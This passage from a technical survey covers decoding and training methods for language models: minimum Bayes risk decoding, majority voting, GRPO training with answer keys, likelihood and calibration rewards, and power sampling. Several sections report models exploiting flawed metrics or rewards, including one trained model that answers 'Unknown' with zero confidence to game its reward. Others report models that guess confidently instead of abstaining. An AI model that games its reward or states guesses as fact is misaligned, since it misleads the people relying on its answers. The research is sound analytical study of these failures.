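This is good evidence that the probabilities are reasonable beliefs about translations in general, but weaker evidence about any one sentence, since a model can get lengths and word counts right overall and still mistranslate. Yoshida agrees that researchers should judge a model by its whole distribution, but looks for the cause of bad modes instead of calling them arbitrary. The misspelled stories in the previous section support Yoshida on this point, because their mode was good even though it had a tiny share of the probability.

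### Learned metrics and professional translators

METEOR gives little credit to a good translation in unusual words. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, tried the method with several similarity measures, including two versions of BLEURT, the learned metric from the previous section, whose developers fitted it to human ratings of translations. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence, which meant a million comparisons for each. Nine professional translators then marked the errors in the results, with 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. These are the results from English to German:

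| Translation | Error score | Log-likelihood | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.388 | −38.0 | 31.5 |
| Beam search | 2.030 | −11.5 | 34.3 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, BLEU | 1.855 | −11.2 | 34.7 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, YiSi | 2.445 | −11.4 | 34.2 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, BLEURT 0.1 | 1.571 | −18.7 | 29.2 |
| Minimum Bayes risk, BLEURT 0.2 | 1.661 | −24.4 | 25.4 |

BLEURT 0.1 closed a little over a quarter of the gap between beam search and the human translator. The translations it selected were far less probable than beam search's and scored much lower on BLEU. BLEU and YiSi, which both measure overlap with the other samples, selected outputs about as probable as beam search's, because the most common wording overlaps with the most samples. Beam search missed the meaning of one German sentence, which described an outbreak as having come "mit Ansage", an idiom for something that people could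 see coming. It produced "with announcement", at a log-likelihood of −2.82, while a human translator wrote "predictably", at −18.1.

From German to English, BLEURT 0.2 also had a lower error score than beam search (0.272 against 0.345), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Freitag and colleagues also showed that the method needs a good model. With a model a quarter of the size, minimum Bayes risk decoding raised the BLEURT score slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but translators' ratings fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. The samples were apparently too poor to stand in for human references.

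Comparing samples also protects against outliers. Freitag and colleagues tried choosing the sample that scored highest on a quality-estimation metric, which uses only the source sentence and one candidate. Translators rated the results 4.05 with one such metric and 3.44 with another, compared with 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for minimum Bayes risk decoding with BLEURT. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source. A faulty metric can give such a sample a mistakenly high score, but the sample is unlikely to resemble most of the others.

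### Exploiting the metric

The protection is only partial, because a decoder that picks the highest scorer out of hundreds of candidates will also favor whatever the metric wrongly rewards. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested this with 128 samples per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general-purpose language model. In professional-style error marking of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, choosing by a single metric generally gave no better translations than greedy decoding, and in some cases gave significantly worse ones.

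In one Chinese passage, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't yet but can go out that afternoon. The metrics MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation saying that the seller didn't have the item in stock. The human rater gave it 10 points for accuracy errors. On MetricX, where lower is better, it scored 0.259, while the accurate greedy translation scored 0.659. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that metrics like MetricX are vulnerable because they compare a candidate only with other samples, not with the source, so a fluent mistake that many samples share scores well.

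Using a different metric to grade the results doesn't solve the problem, because metrics share faults. Human raters scored translations chosen by one metric, MetricX-QE, below those from greedy decoding, while six other learned metrics scored them higher. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), who organized the annual translation competition WMT25, cautioned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic rankings might favor systems that use minimum Bayes risk decoding or re-ranking, and left the official ranking to human evaluation.

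Kovacs and colleagues think the clear gain that Freitag and colleagues' raters saw three years earlier came mostly from fluency and style. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, so in their view there was little left to gain, and the loss of accuracy became visible. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly, and they had only one rater per translation.

They addressed this by combining metrics. Each metric ranks the 128 samples, and the decoder returns the sample with the best average rank. In the shipping example, two other metrics scored the out-of-stock translation poorly, so the decoder returned an accurate one. Across all the languages, the best combination significantly outperformed greedy decoding in the human evaluation.

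Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found the problem with all five metrics they used for choosing. When they chose by BLEURT, for example, BLEURT rose by 7.4 points and BLEU fell by 1.4. Their remedy is to split the table of similarities between samples into components by singular value decomposition, keep the largest one, two or three, and discard the rest as noise. When they chose by BLEURT and kept two components, BLEU recovered by 0.17 points and BLEURT fell by 0.06. These are small changes in automatic metrics, and Kovacs and colleagues' results are a reason to wait for human ratings before trusting them.

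### Majority voting

For questions with a short final answer, the same rule becomes a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the decoder compares only the final answers and returns the most common one. If the similarity is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, a solution's average similarity is its answer's share of the vote. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) makes this connection, and *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) interprets the "consensus" scores of reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in the same way.

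Exact match worked badly for whole translations because it split the credit among different wordings. In voting on math problems, only the final answers have to match, so samples that reach the same answer through different reasoning count together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an early result in which voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

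The right answer can win without a majority if it gets more votes than any other answer. If a model is right 30% of the time and its errors are spread over ten wrong answers at 7% each, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If one misconception produces the same wrong answer the other 70% of the time, as in this report's opening example, a vote over 41 samples is right less than 1% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample. Accuracy can therefore rise steadily with the number of samples, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes, only for questions where the right answer is the model's most common one.

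Polling different models helps only if their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that such votes are more accurate when the models choose different wrong answers, and that shared errors can produce a wrong majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy, but errors that concentrated would be hard for any vote to overcome. Researchers have still used majority votes as a reward in training.

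### Open-ended instructions

Responses to a request for advice or a story have no short answer to count. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) used a model judge to measure similarity. The judge graded each of 30 responses from 1 to 5, using each of the other responses as the reference answer. The researchers compared this method with greedy decoding on AlpacaEval 2.0, which counts wins against GPT-4's answers, and MT-Bench, which scores responses out of 10. They averaged the results over five Llama models.

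| How the response was chosen | AlpacaEval 2.0 (points) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, with other responses as references | +3.6 | +0.28 |
| Same judge, without references | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| BERTScore, a word-level similarity metric | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| Similarity of whole-text embeddings | −1.4 | +0.03 |

The judge did about twice as well when it had other responses to compare with, even though none of them was known to be good. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges grade better with a reference, and that averaging over many comparisons evens out their mistakes. The embeddings, numerical summaries of a text's meaning, may have been too coarse to separate responses with similar content. Another model judge, GPT-4o, graded the final results, which again raises the worry about shared faults, but Wu and colleagues report that its verdicts agreed with the results of a human study.

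Choosing by agreement can also favor a response that mixes incompatible answers. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a support agent who must answer a complaint about a router with either repair steps or a draft email to the store, but not both. Ordinary minimum Bayes risk decoding chose a response that mixed the two because it partly resembled all the others. In a test on 3,000 sets of responses of several kinds, such as lists and paragraphs, the chosen response was the best of its own kind only 48% of the time with BLEURT and 36% with BERTScore.

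Their simplest fix gives no credit for similarities below a threshold, so an email's score depends mainly on its resemblance to other emails. On first-turn MT-Bench questions, this raised a 13-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%. That is only 11 more wins in 80 questions, and the same fix slightly lowered scores on follow-up questions and on AlpacaEval. Such a high win rate for a small model against GPT-4o may also reflect the 7-billion-parameter judge more than the quality of the answers.

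### Same samples, different answers

The choice of answer depends heavily on the similarity measure, which is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose five samples answer a question with 2, 2, 3, 9 and 14. Exact match selects 2, the most common answer. Penalizing the distance from the other answers selects 3, the median. Penalizing the squared distance favors 6, the mean, which none of the samples gave. For answers with a known structure, *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) computes the best response directly, even if the model never wrote it, and reports better results than choosing among the samples.

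The model assigns the same probabilities to answers in all three cases, and the similarity measure determines what counts as a good answer given those probabilities. BLEURT's standard came from people's ratings of earlier translations. Majority voting uses exact match, as grading with an answer key would, but compares the samples with each other instead of with a key.

*Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) expresses the dependence mathematically by splitting the method's error into parts. One part, the bias, is the gap between the quality people would assign to an output and the quality the measure estimates from the samples. More samples make the average similarity more precise, but they can't correct a measure that gives high scores to the wrong things. Reducing the bias directly would require human ratings of the candidates, which the method was meant to avoid.

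## Reasoning models trained on answers that can be checked

Many problems in mathematics and programming have an answer key or a test suite, which developers can use to compute the reward in reinforcement learning. This method is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A majority vote, by contrast, compares a model's answers with each other because there is no answer key.

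### Training against an answer key

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. They started from a pretrained model and skipped fine-tuning on human-written solutions. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the answer key. For programming, it ran the model's code on test cases. The only other reward was for using a format that separated the reasoning from the answer.

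Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with other answers to the same question. Every training step used 32 questions, with 16 sampled answers to each. If the answers to one question earn rewards r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. A cap on how much each token's probability can change keeps a single update from changing the model too much.

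If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries produces a right answer in only 1.6% of groups of 16.

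Guo and colleagues kept a KL penalty but made it very weak (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep the model close to its starting point. The main limit was that training could reward only answers the model happened to write.

Over 10,400 training steps, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 samples raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, and the model began to revisit its earlier reasoning, although the reward didn't depend on either.

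The answer key did not specify other qualities of the output. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, with added examples of readable reasoning, general writing data, and rewards from learned models of helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 95.9 | 97.3 |
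| AlpacaEval 2.0, preference for responses | 24.7 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, preference for responses | 53.6 | 92.3 |

The extra training barely changed the mathematics scores, but it greatly improved scores on tests where a judge picks the response it prefers. Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could teach the model to exploit the reward model. For the same reason, they avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems.

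### New ability or concentrated ability

The pretraining data for DeepSeek's base model included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this data let the model produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and make more likely.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether such training adds anything beyond that. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, and it measures how many problems a model can solve at all when k is large.

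The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems that include images. They also found that the base models were already reasonably likely to produce the trained models' reasoning. They concluded that the training had made correct solutions easier to sample but had reduced the range of problems the model could solve.

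A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the trained model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one sample per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 11%. With 128 samples, the trained model reaches only 50%, while the base model reaches 96%.

The formula for the penalized optimum in the first section doesn't predict this loss, because the optimum raises the probability of a correct answer on every question. Actual training departs from the optimum because it uses only a few samples per question and because one network has to answer all the questions. An update that favors an approach suited to problem A can make the approach needed for problem B less likely.

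Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 of these in a set of grade-school problems, and for 24 of them it had produced valid reasoning at least once. On AIME, it had done so in 5 of 6 clear cases. The AIME sample is tiny, but the programming results also support the conclusion that the correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses, because a random guess almost never passes a full test suite.

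Whether this counts as "no new ability" depends on how many samples one allows, since even random typing would produce a proof with enough tries. A person with no answer key can't pick out a correct solution that appears once in 128 samples, so for them, going from 15.6% to 77.9% on the first try is a large gain, wherever the ability came from. Still, other results fit the view that much of the ability was already there. Some sampling methods match these gains without a checker, and random rewards have raised some models' scores.

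Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggested that longer training or better exploration might do more. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studied the broader question of how reinforcement learning interacts with earlier training stages. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. This is plausible under GRPO. A solution with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in a group of 16, but practice on easier problems could make its steps common enough for the solution to appear and earn a reward.

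The narrowing also depends on how the reward is calculated. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to list three different answers in one response and rewarded each correct one. On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, each list contained 0.79 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.62 for three samples from a model trained to give one answer. However, the list model's first answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model.

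Nor does training against a checker reliably turn the model into a checker. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge whether their own solutions were right. They then had the models judge solutions by another model. These are the percentages of correct judgements:

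| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models trained to judge also became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained to judge averaged 38.4% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 38.9% for the model trained to solve, and used about a quarter as many tokens. Training to judge still required an answer key to determine which judgements earned a reward.

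### Rewarding reasoning that makes a reference answer likely

No program can match a page-long proof against a key, but a dataset may contain a proof that somebody wrote. Several methods use such reference answers as a substitute for a checker. The model writes its reasoning z for a prompt p, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer a\*, or the logarithm of that probability:

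R = log q(a\* | p, z)

Reasoning that makes the reference answer easier to predict earns a higher reward. The model doesn't need to write an answer of its own.

Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward matters when answers are long. Suppose a reference proof has 200 tokens, and better reasoning raises the average probability per token from 0.50 to 0.55. The probability of the whole proof rises from about 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁵², so a reward equal to that probability is practically zero in both cases. The log-probability rises from −139 to −120, a difference large enough for training to use.

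*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems the models solved with greedy decoding.

| Model and dataset | Before training | Right or wrong | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
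| Llama, MATH | 17.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 28.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 |

On problems with short answers, the likelihood rewards matched or slightly beat the right-or-wrong reward. But when answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, the log-probability reward did clearly worse than the right-or-wrong reward. Qwen scored 44.2% on MATH when trained with the log-probability reward, compared with 55.4% when trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

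The gap arises because a right-or-wrong reward hardly distinguishes between giving the correct answer a probability of 0.01 and giving it none, while the log-probability reward differs enormously between the two. The model trained on log-probabilities therefore keeps some probability on every plausible answer. This makes its samples less accurate but its probabilities better. Its perplexity on Qwen's MATH reference answers was 1.6, compared with 8.3 after right-or-wrong training.

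For long answers, the method did no better than supervised fine-tuning. On proofs, training Llama with the log-probability reward lowered perplexity from 3.62 to 3.04, the same level that supervised fine-tuning reached without reasoning. The model's reasoning had shrunk from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter reasoning was associated with higher rewards early in training, which may have started the collapse. Penalties for short reasoning preserved its length but lowered performance. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that an earlier study did beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers, after training for about ten times as long.

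The experiment also doesn't show whether the proofs were good. For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted the reference text. A proof may be valid but very unlike the reference because it takes a different route, or flawed but share most of the reference's words. The reward is essentially the pretraining loss with some reasoning placed before the text, so the person who wrote the reference answer still sets the standard.

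### Why error-free text still produces errors

Even a direct check can encourage the wrong behavior, such as giving false answers about facts. These errors begin in pretraining. A model trained on text containing a misconception will repeat it, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model would state falsehoods even if everything in its training text were true.

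If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a well-fitted model gives each date a probability of about 1/365, because it has learned that "was born on" usually precedes a date and that all dates are about equally common. Nearly every date it samples is therefore wrong. Always answering "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would poorly predict text in which people state birthdays.

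The general proof uses the model as a classifier of true and false statements. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, with sizes |V| and |E|. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Its test consists half of statements drawn from the true text and half of falsehoods drawn evenly from E. Then

model's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

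where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model and the true text give to the accepted statements. Each accepted falsehood has a model probability above 1/|E| but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, which gives the factor of 2. Rejected truths also lead to errors. If δ is small, the model gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as the true text does. The valid ones among them can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, so the rest must go to falsehoods. Next-token training tends to make δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the loss.

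For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, a standard estimate of how much probability belongs to facts not yet seen. If that share is 20%, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the correction terms lower this bound to about 19%, minus δ.

The bound doesn't explain every false statement. Models have often invented references even though publications are usually mentioned many times, and Kalai and colleagues suggest this may come from how the network represents publications. Some errors also follow a pattern that training can fix. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly. Reasoning can't recover a birthday that was never in the data, but a model can decline to answer.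 For that reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations (plausible false statements) aren't inevitable.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Right-or-wrong grading makes declining to answer a losing choice. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns 0. If each error costs 3 points, the guess earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, and abstaining is better. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 3 corresponds to t = 0.75. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.)

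Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The reward used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero has the same property. If 3 of 16 responses are correct guesses, GRPO gives those three an advantage of 2.08 and each of the others −0.48, whether it is a confident error or "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard against wrong answers, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On 4,326 factual questions, the safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would therefore give GPT-5 a lower score with the safeguard. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and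 Claude Opus 4.5 also lost accuracy with it.

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in the question. When the rule was stated, the models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, and the safeguard improved every model's score under every rule. But without the safeguard, the models still weren't cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below the zero they would have received for never answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty in real prompts. The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a safeguard, but it doesn't measure how much existing hallucination those scores have caused.

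Models differ widely in how much they guess. Kalai and colleagues report that, on the same 4,326 questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. o4-mini would still rank slightly higher by accuracy. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs another factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses, instead of abstaining, on the questions it fails to answer correctly. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a rate of nearly 90%, even though its accuracy of 57% was the highest any model had reached on the test.

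This rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5.5 would have answered 57 correctly and roughly 38 wrongly, and abstained on about 5. GPT-5-mini's abstentions suggest that pretraining does not make such frequent guessing unavoidable, since that model learned from text too.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also give an answer together with its confidence, and training can reward both. Puri and colleagues describe a reward that Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025. If the model states a confidence c, the reward is

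- 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer
- −c² for a wrong answer

This is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score, which is the squared error of the stated confidence c. If an answer has a true chance p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its chance accurately.

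*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connects this reward with the error penalties. A model that states a confidence of 0.6 would in effect answer under any rule with a threshold below 0.6. Averaging Kalai and colleagues' scores over all thresholds t, with weight 2(1 − t), gives exactly the reward above.

The balance between the two parts matters. If the squared error counts double, the best expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model can then do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with several such rewards. These are its accuracies on easy and hard questions from HotpotQA-Modified, a reading test with some of the relevant passages removed, and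 on easy problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset:

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the squared error counted double, the model gave up mostly on hard questions in the reading test and on every question in DeepMath. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With equal weights, its accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained only on correctness. Its stated confidence also matched its accuracy well on a separate mathematics dataset, whereas the model trained only on correctness was overconfident.

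A reward proved safe from this kind of exploitation can still train badly. Another scheme that Tan and colleagues proved safe cut accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33.1%. All of these rewards also need an answer key during training, because comparing stated confidence with accuracy requires knowing which answers are right.

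## Sampling more often from what a base model finds likely

Yue and colleagues argued that training on checked answers mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already write. If so, the model's own likelihoods might identify those solutions without an answer key. Searching for the single most likely output has produced empty translations and looping stories, but a more moderate method, called sharpening, samples likely outputs more often than the model normally would. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) found that sharpening made small models much better at mathematics and programming with no training and no checker. Its results are the strongest evidence that likelihood alone can select better answers.

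### The power distribution

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability of every complete output to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1:

π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α

At α = 1 the sampling distribution is the model's own, and as α grows it concentrates on the model's most likely output. If one output is twice as likely as another under the model, it is 16 times as likely at α = 4.

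Sampling at a temperature of 1/α uses the same power but applies it to one token at a time, without regard to what can follow. Suppose a model writes only three texts: ab with probability 0.44, and ba and bb with 0.28 each. With α = 2, the two methods weight the first token differently:

| First token | Model's probability | Weight in the power distribution | Weight at low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
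| a | 0.44 | 0.44² = 0.194 | 0.44² = 0.194 |
| b | 0.56 | 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157 | (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314 |

After rescaling, text sampled from the power distribution starts with "a" 55% of the time, compared with 38% at low temperature. Low temperature favors "b" because "b" is the more common first token, even though "ab" is the most likely text.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with reasoning. An imaginary model asked for 2 + 2 guesses immediately with probability 0.6 and is then right 55% of the time. Otherwise it plans a calculation first and is right 95% of the time, so ordinary samples are right 71% of the time overall. With α = 4, low temperature makes the model guess more often and raises its accuracy only to 74%, while the power distribution favors planning and reaches 86%. The example assumes that the planned, correct solution is the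 single most likely text, and the method's success depends on how often that is true of real problems.

Ji and colleagues also show exactly how the two methods are related. The power distribution's probability for a next token is proportional to the low-temperature probability multiplied by

Σ p(continuation)^α

where the sum covers every way of finishing the text after that token. This factor is large when a few continuations are very likely, and small when the probability is spread over many.

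### Resampling and accepting

Nobody can compute a sum over every possible text. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953 and needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Extend the text by 192 tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and write a new version from there to the end.
3. Keep either the new version or the old one, with odds that depend on their likelihoods.
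4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1.

If the model writes the new versions by ordinary sampling, the probability of accepting one is

min(1, r^(α − 1)), where r = p(new text) / p(old text)

The exponent is α − 1 instead of α because ordinary sampling already proposes likely texts more often. At α = 4, the sampler always accepts a new version that is more likely than the current one, and accepts one that is half as likely with probability 1/8. Karan and Du generated the new versions at a temperature of 0.25, which requires a different correction based on the same principle. With enough repetitions, the results follow the power distribution.

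Karan and Du calculate that the rewriting makes the sampler generate 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers averaging 679 tokens.

### Results with and without an answer key

Karan and Du compared their sampler with a model trained by GRPO on mathematics problems with known answers. These are the percentages that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got right on MATH500, on the short Python problems of HumanEval, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions:

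| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the GRPO model had not been trained on. However, low temperature alone provides 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling gains on MATH500, with no extra compute.

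Low temperature is also the more reliable baseline, because its scores vary less between research groups. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, three groups measured 49.8%, 39.0% and 35.9% with ordinary sampling, but 62.8%, 63.1% and 62.3% at low temperature. One of these groups, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), whose paper's main title is also *Reasoning with Sampling*, reran Karan and Du's sampler. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampler scored 73.1% on MATH500, compared with 68.3% at low temperature, so it does add a modest gain.

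Karan and Du's largest win over GRPO is weak evidence for power sampling. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 21.3% on HumanEval before GRPO training and only 13.4% after it. Power sampling scored 73.2%, but low temperature alone reached 58.5%.

Karan and Du also tried requests that have no answer key, such as asking for recommendations. These are the win rates against GPT-4-turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length:

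| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.61 | 7.05 | 14.82 |
| Low temperature | 2.09 | 5.29 | 18.15 |
| Power sampling | 2.88 | 8.59 | 17.65 |
| GRPO | 2.38 | 7.62 | 16.74 |

Power sampling beat ordinary sampling and GRPO on all three models, but low-temperature sampling did best on Phi-3.5-mini. The differences are small: for Qwen2.5-7B, the gain over ordinary sampling is about 12 of the 805 prompts. Karan and Du raised the proposal temperature to 0.5 for this test because it improved the scores, which may have made the method look slightly better than it is. They took these results as a sign that power sampling works beyond checkable problems, but the evidence is weak.

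### Selecting likely answers without the power distribution

Power sampling might work because the power distribution is a good target, or merely because the sampler keeps the more likely of the texts it tries. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) presents strong evidence for the second, simpler explanation.

The samplers don't reach their target within a realistic budget. In 400 steps of Karan and Du's method, the sampler got stuck more as α rose, and it accepted almost only texts that were more likely than the current one. The log-likelihoods of competing versions differ by tens of nats, so the exact value of α hardly affects which one the sampler keeps.

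Two faster methods had similar problems. Ji and colleagues estimate the sum over continuations by sampling a few continuations of each candidate. Their method took 0.22 minutes per MATH500 problem, compared with 2.5 for Karan and Du's sampler, and scored slightly higher. But Talwar and colleagues point out that the most likely sampled continuation dominates the estimate, so the method in effect picks the candidate with the most likely continuation. Power-SMC, a sampler by Azizi and colleagues, develops many partial answers in parallel, dropping those with low weights and copying the others. In one run with 64 partial answers, the final set had only six distinct beginnings.

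Talwar and colleagues then built a deliberately simple method. It writes 16 answers in parallel at low temperature, and after every 64 tokens it keeps the four most likely partial answers and copies them to replace the rest. They also tried best-of-N selection, which writes several complete answers and returns the one with the highest log-likelihood, either in total or averaged per token. These are the MATH500 scores:

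| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-N, total | 62.6 | 75.9 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N, average | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Repeated selection of partial answers | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |

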